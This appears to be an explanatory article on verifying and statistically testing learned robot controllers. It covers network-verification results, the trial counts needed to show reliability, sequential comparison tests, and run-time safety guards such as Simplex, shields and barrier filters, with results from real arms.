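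In the hardest of four tasks, a simulated unicycle moving at constant speed had to steer itself to a target area from as many starting states as possible. The software divided all positions and headings into 642,663 small boxes. Starting with the boxes in the target area, it repeatedly added every box from which some action was certain to lead into a box already included, until it could add no more. For the network, it did the same but considered only the action that the network would choose. In both cases, the unicycle is guaranteed to be able to reach the target from the boxes included at the end.

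| Task | Learned: time | Learned: states with a guarantee | Table: time | Table: states with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering rocket | 2,842 s | 76.8% | 179 s | 76.8% |
| Unstable system with two inputs | 2,328 s | 25.5% | 99 s | 25.5% |
| Voltage converter | 1,394 s | 92.8% | 380 s | 93.6% |
| Unicycle | 5,612 s | 79.5% | 136 s | 93.7% |

The learned controllers took 4 to 41 times as long as the table, and none had a guarantee for more states. Their times include training, which alternated with the proof.

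The network's advantage was its size. For the unicycle, it took 977 bytes, compared with 43,664 for the table. But the table also records where its guarantee applies, and storing that information separately for the network took another 52,432 bytes, which more than canceled the saving. For the rocket, the network was much smaller even with this record, at 2,594 bytes compared with 13,791 for the table.

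Tables suit these tasks because each task has only two or three state variables and a few possible actions. If each variable were divided into 100 intervals, a table for six variables would need a trillion boxes. The comparison therefore shows that a network can take more work to verify when a table is practical, but it is weak evidence about tasks such as plugging in a connector by camera and touch.

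### What the proofs leave out

Camera images make it hard even to state the requirement. For the Turtlebot, "an obstacle is straight ahead" means that one laser reading is below 0.185 m. A small 100-by-100-pixel color image has 30,000 numbers, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of them show a person's hand. A proof that tiny changes to one photograph don't matter does not apply to a photograph taken from another angle.

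One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a network that generates road images from five numbers, one of which sets the distance to the vehicle ahead. A requirement about distance then becomes a range for that number. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

The racing car's shiny walls illustrate an error in the physical model, and simplifications in the prover can have a similar effect. Sasaki and colleagues note that immrax, one of the four ARCH-COMP tools, assumes that the controller reacts continuously. The controllers in these problems act at intervals, such as every tenth of a second, so immrax's results apply to a slightly different system.

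Rounding can also make a proved controller unsafe, because most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, while a computer stores each with a limited number of digits. If a proof allows a robot moving toward a wall to stop exactly at the wall, even a slight rounding error in its speed could cause a collision. Teuber and colleagues found a similar flaw in an existing proof for cruise control, which relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. They changed the controller's permitted choices to leave room for error and proved the system safe again.

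Allowing for such errors increased the checking time from 2 to 9 minutes for the cruise-control network, and from 19 to 27 minutes and 16 to 19 minutes for the two aircraft networks. Generating code that kept rounding errors within the proved limits took a further 1.5 to 2 hours per network. These times are practical for networks of a few hundred units.

Rounding also complicates the search for faults. A prover may report an input that very slightly breaks a requirement, while the same network run on another computer barely satisfies it. In 2026, VNN-COMP tightened its rules so that an input counts as a definite violation only if it breaks the original requirement with no tolerance on a fixed reference version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the closest cases can still depend on how the computer does the arithmetic.

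The large controllers now common in robotics research are far too large for these methods. Neither 2026 competition included a vision-language-action model or a diffusion policy. VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark uses networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while vision-language-action models, which are built from the same kind of parts, typically have hundreds of millions or billions.

Transformers are also hard to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so splitting units into "on" and "off" no longer leaves simple linear formulas. A diffusion policy runs its network several times to produce one movement, which multiplies the number of units a proof must handle, much as the Turtlebot's 12 decisions did. It also starts from random numbers, so a proof would have to cover every possible starting value or give only a probability.

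Some provers offer probabilities for networks too large for an ordinary proof. One of them, NNV, uses a method called conformal prediction, which runs the network on a sample of inputs and calculates a range that should contain its next output with, for example, 99% probability. This works for much larger networks because the method needs only their inputs and outputs. But the probability is valid only if later inputs come from the same mix of situations as the sample, and moving the robot's camera could change that mix.

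## How many trials does it take to show that a robot is reliable?

When a network is too large for a useful proof, engineers have to run the robot many times and count the failures. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because a robot that fails once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of getting through a hundred without a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails each attempt with probability p, and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see how large p could plausibly be, find the value that gives such a record only a 5% chance:

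(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

A controller that Luo and colleagues trained put an HDMI plug into a moving socket 1,637 times without failing, so its failure rate is probably below 3/1,637, or 0.18%. That is strong evidence by the standards of robotics research, but the rate could still be as high as one failure in every 546 insertions. At ten seconds per insertion, that would mean a failure about every hour and a half.

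Luo and colleagues name a test of "99.999%" reliability as future work. Each additional nine takes ten times as many trials:

| Success rate to show | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 50 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 3.5 days |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 35 days |

The HDMI insertions took 1.1 seconds on average, so 300,000 insertions alone would take about four days. The robot would also have to pull the plug out and reset each time, and the connectors would wear out.

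A robot must be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it just meets the target, failing on average once in 100,000 attempts, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. If it fails on average once in a million attempts, the chance is 74%. Allowing one failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to about 474,000.

### What the calculation assumes

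The formula treats every trial as independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be linked by a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous operation. If a plug is slightly bent, for example, every trial that day is harder. When engineers run trials in sessions of m, and results within a session have a correlation of ρ, n trials are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

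independent ones. With 1,000 trials per session and a correlation of just 0.01, 300,000 trials are worth about 27,000.

The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. In the HDMI trials the socket moved at up to 2.5 cm per second, so the 0.18% figure doesn't apply to a socket that moves faster.

A factory that wants to use a particular controller needs that controller's own failure rate, because pooling results from several controllers can hide a bad one. Luo and colleagues' overall success rate of 99.8% over 13,096 trials combines nine controllers, one for each pairing of three connectors with three sets of sensors. The detailed results list failures only with the USB connector. One USB controller failed in 10 of 649 trials (1.5%) at a new position and angle, more than seven times the pooled failure rate.

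A team that retrains its robot every month could never finish a 35-day test, because retraining puts earlier results in doubt. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested robots at Toyota Research Institute that had learned many tasks from demonstrations. After the tests, they discovered that a coding error had wrongly scaled some of the training data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they checked the error's effect with a smaller set of simulated trials.

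Different saved versions from one training run also count as different controllers. *SuperSuit* (2026) describes tests of three saved versions of each controller, with 20 real trials per task for each version. It reports the best version's result instead of pooling all 60 trials, and acknowledges that this makes the success rates look higher. If all three versions had a true success rate of 70%, the best result would average about 79%.

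Non-independent trials, unrepresentative conditions and pooling distort test results for hand-coded routines as much as for learned controllers. Editing a routine usually invalidates fewer earlier results than retraining a network, because the results for unchanged stages may still hold.

### How precise are recent robot tests?

Most published tests are far smaller than the HDMI one, and some reports omit the number of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered robot hands. Only 70 gave the number of trials behind a success rate. Of the 98 that defined success, no two used the same definition. One required the hand to hold an object for 20 seconds, and another required half a second in simulation.

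Once a robot has failed some trials, researchers usually report a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true success rate. For rates near 50%, a 95% interval after n trials extends about 1/√n on either side of the measured rate, so 100 trials give plus or minus 10 percentage points. Narrowing that to 1 point takes 10,000 trials.

*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) gives a typical result, in which a robot assembled a gear in 25 of 30 attempts. Its interval is about as wide as those in the other two studies:

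| Study | Real trials behind one result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *SuperSuit* | 20, with 17 successes | 64.0% to 94.8% |
| *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding* | 30, with 25 successes | 66.4% to 92.7% |
| Barreiros and colleagues | 50 | Usually 20 to 30 points wide |

Barreiros and colleagues ran 1,800 real trials and over 47,000 simulated ones, but split them among many combinations of task, controller and conditions. They took unusual care to make the comparisons fair. The people running the real trials didn't know which controller they were testing, ran the trials in random order, and reset the scene by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise, because most use fewer trials and weaker statistics.

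A second group of reviewers rechecked about 27% of the recorded real trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those. An error of that size matters little when comparing a controller that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 80% of the time, but it would obscure a failure rate of one in 100,000. A test at that level therefore needs an automatic and almost faultless way of detecting failures.

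### Comparing two controllers

Engineers often want to know only whether a new controller is better than the old one. *Physical AI* notes that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only by chance. If two controllers both succeed 65% of the time, their results over 20 trials each will differ by at least 10 percentage points in about 62% of comparisons.

Adding trials until one controller is clearly ahead makes a false result more likely, because each check of the data is another chance to get one. If someone applies an ordinary test with a 5% error rate ten times as results come in, the chance of declaring a false winner rises to about 19%.

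Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials, such as 500 per controller, and an acceptable chance of error, such as 5%. The method spreads the 5% evenly over the 500 steps. For each step, a computer calculates how likely each pair of scores, such as 12 successes against 4, would be if the controllers were equally good. It then marks as many pairs as possible as "stop", favoring unlikely ones, while keeping the total chance of a false stop within the share of the 5% allotted so far.

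Smaller differences in success rate take more trials to detect. About 20 trials each were enough to distinguish two towel-folding controllers with success rates of 56% and 92%, although the researchers had run 50. Those 50 trials used just five starting arrangements, ten times each, so they are weak evidence about how the controllers would perform from a sixth arrangement. In a task that involved putting a carrot on a plate, 100 trials each were not enough to distinguish controllers that scored 68% and 76%. If those were the true rates, the evaluator would have to plan for up to 500 trials each.

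Partial credit can make the comparison faster, because a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both count as failures in a pass-or-fail test. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, score each attempt between 0 and 1 and keep a running total of the evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials they multiply X by

1 + ξ(new score − old score)

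where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier results. If the new controller is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop when X reaches 20 and declare the new controller better with 95% confidence. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which the new controller scores 1 and the old one 0 are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. On existing data from over 4,500 real trials and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test of fixed size.

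Ranking many controllers is harder, since ten controllers make 45 pairs to compare. A simple correction divides the 5% error allowance among the pairs, leaving about 0.1% for each. *AnyRank* (2026) proposes a sequential method that instead shifts the allowance between comparisons.

These methods also assume independent trials. They can show that one controller is better than another even when both are far too unreliable for safety-critical work.

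### Correcting a simulation with real trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but the simulator may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the error by running a few situations both in simulation and on the real robot. Their estimate is

average of the simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result)

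Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. Engineers then test it in 50 further situations, each both in simulation and in reality, and it succeeds in 41 of the simulated trials and 35 of the real ones. The correction is (35 − 41)/50, or −12 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 68%.

How much this helps depends on whether the simulator correctly predicts the outcomes of individual trials. The 50 real trials alone give an estimate with a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about 6.5 points. If the simulator was wrong only in the six trials that account for the difference, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 4.8 points. If the simulator's successes are unrelated to the real ones, the standard error is about 8.6 points, which is worse than using the real trials alone.

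In their experiments, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials. They also give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The method requires engineers to draw situations at random from the mix they care about and choose at random which ones to repeat on the real robot.

Simulators can make a robot look worse than it is, as well as better. Barreiros and colleagues found that their robot succeeded more often at turning a mug the right way up in reality than in simulation. The simulator's time limit probably explains the difference, because the real success rate was similarly low when they applied the same limit to recordings of the real trials.

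The rule of three still applies when a simulation is corrected and failures are very rare. Even if the simulator and the real robot agree in all 50 paired trials, they could still disagree in up to 6% of situations, and a million simulated successes wouldn't lower that limit.

### Choosing tests instead of drawing them at random

Random trials mostly repeat easy cases. Suppose engineers know that an insertion routine always succeeds when the starting error is 3 mm or less, and that larger errors occur once in 10,000 insertions. A random test of 300,000 insertions would include only about 30 of these harder cases. The engineers can set up 30 hard cases instead. If the robot succeeds in all of them, its failure rate in hard cases is below about 10%, so its overall failure rate is below about 10% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

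Engineers need fewer trials for a hand-coded routine because they can read the code to see where the robot stops searching for the hole, then concentrate their tests just inside and outside that limit. They still need evidence that the easy cases are safe, since a peg can slide over a hole that its path covers. They also have to measure how often large errors occur, but they can do that without inserting any pegs.

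Nobody can read a large learned controller's limits from its weights, so engineers have to search for failures, for example by repeatedly changing a situation to bring the robot closer to an obstacle. Such a search can miss many failures, as the gradient search did with the Turtlebot networks.

If 1,000 searches for failures find none, 3/1,000 isn't a valid upper bound on the failure rate, because the searches didn't cover situations in the proportions that occur in use. Importance sampling corrects for this by testing dangerous situations more often, then weighting the results to reflect how common each situation is. Badithela and colleagues cite its use in simulation to assess a self-driving system. They also cite predictive red-teaming, in which software predicts whether a robot would succeed in a new setting without running it there. Its rankings of settings have matched those from real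 trials well, but it can find only problems that the predictor can detect.

### Can testing ever show that failures are extremely rare?

Some systems must be far more reliable than 99.999%. Butler and Finelli's classic paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

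At ten seconds per insertion, even the 99.999% insertion robot could fail once every 278 hours. That puts it in Butler and Finelli's lowest reliability class, more than one failure per 1,000 hours. An unseated plug rarely hurts anyone, so a factory may accept that failure rate for insertions but need a much lower one for dangerous movements.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faster testing helps only if the system rarely has to act. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement takes 16 days. An emergency stop may be closer to this case than a controller that makes 20 decisions a second, although staging each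 emergency realistically takes longer than a tenth of a second.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who made a related case together, are known for a Bayesian version of the argument. If every failure rate seems equally likely at first, then after n successes the chance of another n is

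(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

or about one half. After 1,637 perfect insertions, the chance of completing the next 1,637 without a failure is therefore only about 50%, unless engineers have other evidence that the robot is reliable.

One reply is that many systems don't need such extreme figures. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Safety standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

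Large fleets can collect evidence faster than a laboratory. To show that its robots have fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, a company needs 30 million hours of operation without one. Ten thousand robots running day and night would reach that in 125 days. But they would all have to run the same software and do similar work, and the company would have to record every dangerous failure. People would also be exposed to the robots before the evidence was complete.

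Another approach is to combine two systems, either of which can prevent an accident. If each fails once in 100,000 demands and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli object that two programs may fail on the same difficult input, and that nobody can establish independence by experiment at such low failure rates.

The calculation is easier to defend if one system is so simple that it may have no faults. Suppose a learned controller fails once in 100,000 demands, and engineers are 99.9% sure that a simple stop mechanism is faultless. If those two figures are independent, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000 × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100 million. The 99.9% confidence has to come mainly from proof and inspection, and it does not cover hardware failures.

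## Can simple verified code keep a learned controller safe?

Engineers can leave a large network unproved and put a run-time guard between it and the motors. At every control step:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The guard calculates whether the robot would still have a safe way out after taking that action.
3. If so, the robot takes it.
4. If not, a simple fallback, such as braking, takes over.

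The guard and the fallback can be hand-written programs small enough to prove correct. They can prevent most collisions, and sometimes all of them, as long as the sensors and the physical model are accurate. But they can't make the robot finish its job, and they don't suit every hazard.

### A guard based on stopping distance

Take a wheeled robot that moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and needs up to 0.1 s to react. The reaction time includes the wait for the guard's next check and the delay before the brakes grip. The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m before it starts to slow down and 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m while braking, so it needs 0.35 m. In general, the guard must brake when the measured distance falls to

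vT + v²/2b + e

where v is the speed, T the reaction time, b the braking rate and e the largest error in the distance reading. If the sensor can read 5 cm too high, the limit is 0.40 m.

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the guard can often slow the robot instead of stopping it. At 2 m/s the robot needs 1.2 m to stop, but with only 0.2 m of free floor it can still move safely at about 0.7 m/s, before any allowance for sensor error. The robot needs much more room around people because they may walk toward it. It takes 0.6 s to stop from 1 m/s, and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in that time, which raises the minimum distance to 1.31 m plus the allowance for sensor error.

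The proof for a stationary obstacle makes no assumptions about the network, so it would still hold if engineers replaced the network with a random-number generator. It uses the same induction as Mitsch and colleagues' proof for ground robots. The robot starts with enough room to stop, and the guard brakes whenever the proposed action wouldn't leave enough.

Teuber and colleagues needed a prover to show that their network made only permitted choices. A guard restricts the robot to permitted choices during operation, so it works with a network of any size. Engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof, although they still have to retest how well the robot does its job. They may not have to write the guard's check by hand, because ModelPlex, a tool described in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), automatically turns a controller model written for the prover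 KeYmaera X into a check that can run on the robot.

### What each kind of guard must know

Guards differ in how they intervene and in what they need to know:

| Guard | What it does | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Switches to a fallback controller | The states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe |
| Shield | Replaces forbidden actions | A model of which actions lead to a violation |
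| Barrier filter | Makes the smallest change that keeps the action safe | The shapes of the robot and obstacles, and how commands move the robot |
| Speed limit near people | Slows or stops the robot | Where people are, how fast they can move, and the robot's reaction time and braking |
| Force or energy limit | Limits how hard the robot can hit or press | The moving mass, the shape of the part that touches, and what the body part can withstand |

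*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts: a high-performance controller that needs no guarantees, a fallback that guarantees safety but may perform worse, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module has to switch while the robot is still in a recoverable state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as one from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. If a robot moving at 1 m/s is 0.3 m from a wall and can no longer stop in time, its state is already unrecoverable, even though it hasn't hit anything.

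*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes that the fallback doesn't have to be able to do the learned controller's job. It may not even need a proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the guard can instead check the fallback's plans while the system is running. In one of the paper's case studies, F-16 aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

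A shield works on individual actions, and *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes it as an override that steps in only if the system would otherwise violate its specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) identifies the method's main drawback as its need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. For Amir and colleagues' Turtlebot, that model could be a single rule that blocks "forward" when an obstacle is within 18.5 cm, either straight ahead or 30° to one side. The rule would have prevented the collision failures that the prover found in 752 of the 780 networks.

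A barrier filter is more gradual. It uses a barrier function h, here with the sign reversed from the earlier proofs so that h is positive when the robot is safe. Let h be the distance to an obstacle beyond a safety margin. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that engineers choose. With α = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.6 m/s when h is 0.3 m, but at only 0.2 m/s when h is 0.1 m. If the network proposes moving at 1 m/s toward the obstacle and 0.2 m/s sideways, the filter finds the closest permitted command, which is 0.6 m/s toward it and still 0.2 m/s sideways. This version assumes that the robot follows speed commands almost immediately.

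Energy limits allow contact but make it gentle. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) limited an arm's impact energy to 0.265 joules for a person's hand that is free to move, 0.014 joules for a hand that could get clamped, and 0.001 joules near the eye. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so if the moving part acts like a 4 kg mass, these limits correspond to about 36, 8 and 2 cm per second.

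### Where the verification work goes

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an approach that accepts an unverified controller but requires heavy verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic. The formulas may be easier to verify than the assumptions behind them. As with the robot on the wet floor, the proof doesn't apply if the real braking is weaker than assumed, so somebody has to establish the weakest braking the robot will ever have, for example with a heavy load or worn brakes.

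The guard also needs an accurate map of its surroundings. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a barrier filter that protects a whole arm and whatever it is holding. It divides the workspace into small cubes, marks the occupied ones and calculates a barrier function from the result. Processing took 6.5 ms with 3 cm cubes but about two seconds with 0.5 cm cubes, which is far too long if someone is reaching into the workspace. They settled on 3 cm cubes for the whole workspace and 1 cm cubes near the task, which took 8.5 ms.

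In principle, their filter should prevent every collision. Some still happened in simulation, which the researchers attribute to obstacles the sensors did not detect, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and an artifact of the simulator.

The verified code must also run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and the fallback run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash can void it. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Parma, Tonola and colleagues report that their guard missed its 2 ms deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. The robot then repeated its previous command without a check by the guard, which is probably harmless for 2 ms.

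### Tests with real arms

Römer and colleagues tested a braking guard on a Franka research arm that sorted blocks beside a person's hand, took blocks from a moving hand and fed a printed face with a fork. For each new stretch of movement, the guard takes the next part of the planned path and adds a full stop along the same path. It then checks whether a person could get in the way, given sensor error and limits on how fast people move. If no one could, the arm continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

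Without the guard, the arm broke the safety rules 56% of the time, and at least once in every run. Moving while a person could reach it counts as a violation, even if the arm hits nobody. With the guard, the arm never broke the rules in 120 runs. By the rule of three, that record alone shows only that fewer than about 2.5% of runs would contain a violation, so confidence in the guard must rest mainly on the proof and its assumptions. Average task success was 79% without the guard and 80% with it.

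Barrier filters did worse on this measure. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) put an obstacle in the way of an arm that was moving a sponge into a basket or closing a drawer. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without a filter and in none with one, but the filtered arm often failed at the task. The table compares success rates with and without a filter for controllers trained on ordinary demonstrations. Unfiltered runs that completed the task count as successes even if they were unsafe.

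| Test | Guard | Success without guard | Success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, sorting | Brakes along the path | 77% | 80% |
| Römer and colleagues, sorting | Barrier filter | 77% | 43% |
| Huang and colleagues, sponge, π0.5 | Barrier filter | 30% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, drawer, π0.5 | Barrier filter | 45% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, sponge, GR00T N1.5 | Barrier filter | 35% | 40% |
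| Huang and colleagues, drawer, GR00T N1.5 | Barrier filter | 70% | 40% |

Each of these results comes from only 20 or 30 runs, so small differences aren't meaningful. The larger drops plausibly occur because a barrier filter causes a distribution shift by pushing the arm off its learned path into positions the demonstrations never covered. Braking keeps the arm on that path. Römer and colleagues also gave their network no speed readings, so its input doesn't change with the arm's speed.

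But an arm that brakes for a fixed obstacle will wait there forever. For such cases, Huang and colleagues kept the barrier filter and changed the training data. They collected the same number of demonstrations but had the operator take varied routes, such as curves and detours to the left and right. Success with the filter rose to 65–75%, and to 75–90% when the demonstrations included avoiding obstacles. Without the filter, though, π0.5 networks trained on the new demonstrations still hit the obstacle in 20–35% of runs on the sponge task, and in 50–65% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

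Protecting more of the arm can also lower task success. In 1,600 simulated episodes per method, Wilkinson and colleagues' whole-arm filter reduced collisions from 76.9% of episodes to 8.8% and raised task success from 49.1% to 55.5%. With an earlier filter that protected only the gripper, the arm collided in 27% of episodes but completed 68.1% of the tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, but this was a demonstration without a measured comparison.

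Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. The guard in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes, with little change in task success. That rate is still too high for a robot working next to people. *X-Safe* (2026) reports a smaller loss of performance than other guards and confirmed its safety guarantees on real hardware, but those guarantees are probabilistic and apply only where the surroundings hardly move.

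### Unnecessary stops

A guard that assumes the worst about how people will move will often stop the robot unnecessarily. Parma and colleagues compared their guard with a standard industrial method that assumes a person is always approaching at 1.6 m/s. With a minimum distance of 0.25 m, a reaction time of 0.15 s and a braking rate of 2.5 m/s², the standard method doesn't let the robot move toward anyone less than 0.49 m away. The robot must be at least 1.48 m away to move toward someone at 1 m/s.

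In a simulation of just over four hours with recorded human movements, the robot completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place route under the standard method, averaging 15% of its normal speed. Parma and colleagues' guard instead estimates how the person is actually moving, including acceleration, and lets the robot deviate slightly from its path. With this guard, the robot completed 789 laps and reached 93% of its waypoints. With no limit on deviations, it completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the waypoints and swung into the person's workspace.

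The faster guard depends on predictions that can be wrong. In tests on a real arm, people sometimes moved toward it so quickly that the predicted distance fell below the minimum while the arm was still approaching them. The arm couldn't reverse immediately because its acceleration is limited. A larger minimum distance would help, but it would bring back some of the stops.

### A safe robot that gets nowhere

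Suppose a network keeps proposing to move at 1 m/s straight at an obstacle, starting 0.3 m from the safety margin. With α = 2, the barrier filter lets that gap shrink as 0.3 × e⁻²ᵗ, so after three seconds the robot is less than 1 mm from the margin and almost stationary. Its camera images hardly change from then on, so a network without memory or randomness keeps proposing the same movement and the robot stays stuck, like the potential-field navigator in front of its U-shaped wall.

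Wilkinson and colleagues saw this kind of failure when their filter pushed an arm off its path and the network then tried to pick up an object that the filter kept the arm from touching. The network also failed when its next move was unsafe and only a longer detour would have worked.

A shield can prevent a collision but leave the robot stuck in a loop. Suppose the Turtlebot's shield turns the robot right whenever it blocks a forward move. If the network then turns the robot left to face the target again, the robot will keep turning right and left forever. A timer can detect the lack of progress and call a person, but it can't finish the task.

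### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually safe for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but a jet can't stop in midair, so Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a preset roll-and-pull maneuver as its fallback.

A two-legged robot needs active control to stay upright, so it falls over if someone cuts the power. It may weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kg), according to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. A safe fallback would have to lower the robot to the ground in a controlled way, which is much harder to verify than a brake because it takes working motors, balance sensors and free space. The problem is becoming more pressing. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, while international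 safety standards for them are still in development.

Robot arms can have the same problem. If an emergency stop releases the gripper, a heavy part may fall on someone's foot. If the arm stops while pressing a hand against a table, it may keep pressing. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that engineers should define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses its authorization to act. For an arm holding a part, that could mean setting the part down before stopping. The guard then has to detect whether the arm is holding something and determine where the arm can safely put it.

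### Hazards that don't fit a formula

Limits on distance, speed and force are easy to write, but a rule that prevents spills is harder. A guard could keep a cup within 10° of upright, but a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² tilts the liquid's surface by about 11.5° even if the cup stays upright. Whether the liquid spills then depends on how full the cup is. The 10° limit would also stop the robot from pouring a drink.

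Whether a robot's grip crushes an object depends on the object. A grip of 20 newtons won't harm a steel connector but may ruin a ripe peach. In 2018, a robot at a fulfillment center in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on-site, and 24 went to the hospital. EHS Today says that the robot did what its designers intended, but that the safety system didn't account for what the robot was carrying.

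Researchers have trained networks to recognize hazards that nobody can write as a formula. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that this protection is only as good as the learned model. If such a network serves as the guard, the proof no longer covers the most important step, recognizing the hazard.

### Should the guard itself use AI?

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today that AI may guide a robot around a warehouse but should never decide whether it stops for a worker. Because the vehicle may weigh 3,000 pounds, he says, the safety system should follow defined, verifiable logic and keep working when the AI misreads a scene. Bearman is an executive at the robot maker Vecna Robotics, according to SupplyChainBrain.

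The argument for learned perception is that simple sensors provide too little information. A distance sensor can detect an obstacle but not whether it is a person or a pallet, so the guard has to treat every pallet as a person. The sensor also can't detect that a can contains bear repellent. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, an Amazon Robotics proposal for a run-time safety supervisor, Negri (2026) notes that classical safety standards assume engineers can fully specify a machine's behavior at design time.

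Companies are already moving in this direction. *Autonomy Demands Safety* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that AI is changing industrial safety systems. Nvidia sells a robot safety framework called Halos, which can use external cameras to extend what a robot perceives, and its first user was the humanoid maker Agility Robotics (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*). These announcements are not evidence that the approach prevents injuries.

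In research, the separation between the safety filter and learned components has largely disappeared already. Huang and colleagues' filter uses a neural network to find the obstacle in a camera image, so it can't avoid an obstacle that the network misses. Wilkinson and colleagues use a neural network to find the objects that the arm is supposed to touch and remove them from the map of obstacles. If the network mistook a hand for the banana that the arm was meant to pick up, the filter would stop protecting the hand. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) goes further and trains a network to do the filtering itself from ordinary camera images.

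The risk of adding a learned network to a robot's safety system depends on what the network is allowed to change. If a simple scanner always stops the robot at a fixed distance and the network can only add more stops, a person whom the network misses is no worse off than with the scanner alone. The added stops will include more false alarms, which matter most for robots that can't stop safely. If the network can cancel a stop because it has classified something as a pallet, a single mistake can injure someone. Engineers would then have to show that such mistakes are extremely rare, which is very hard to do by testing.

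## How do the two compare on assembly lines, and what must be certified?

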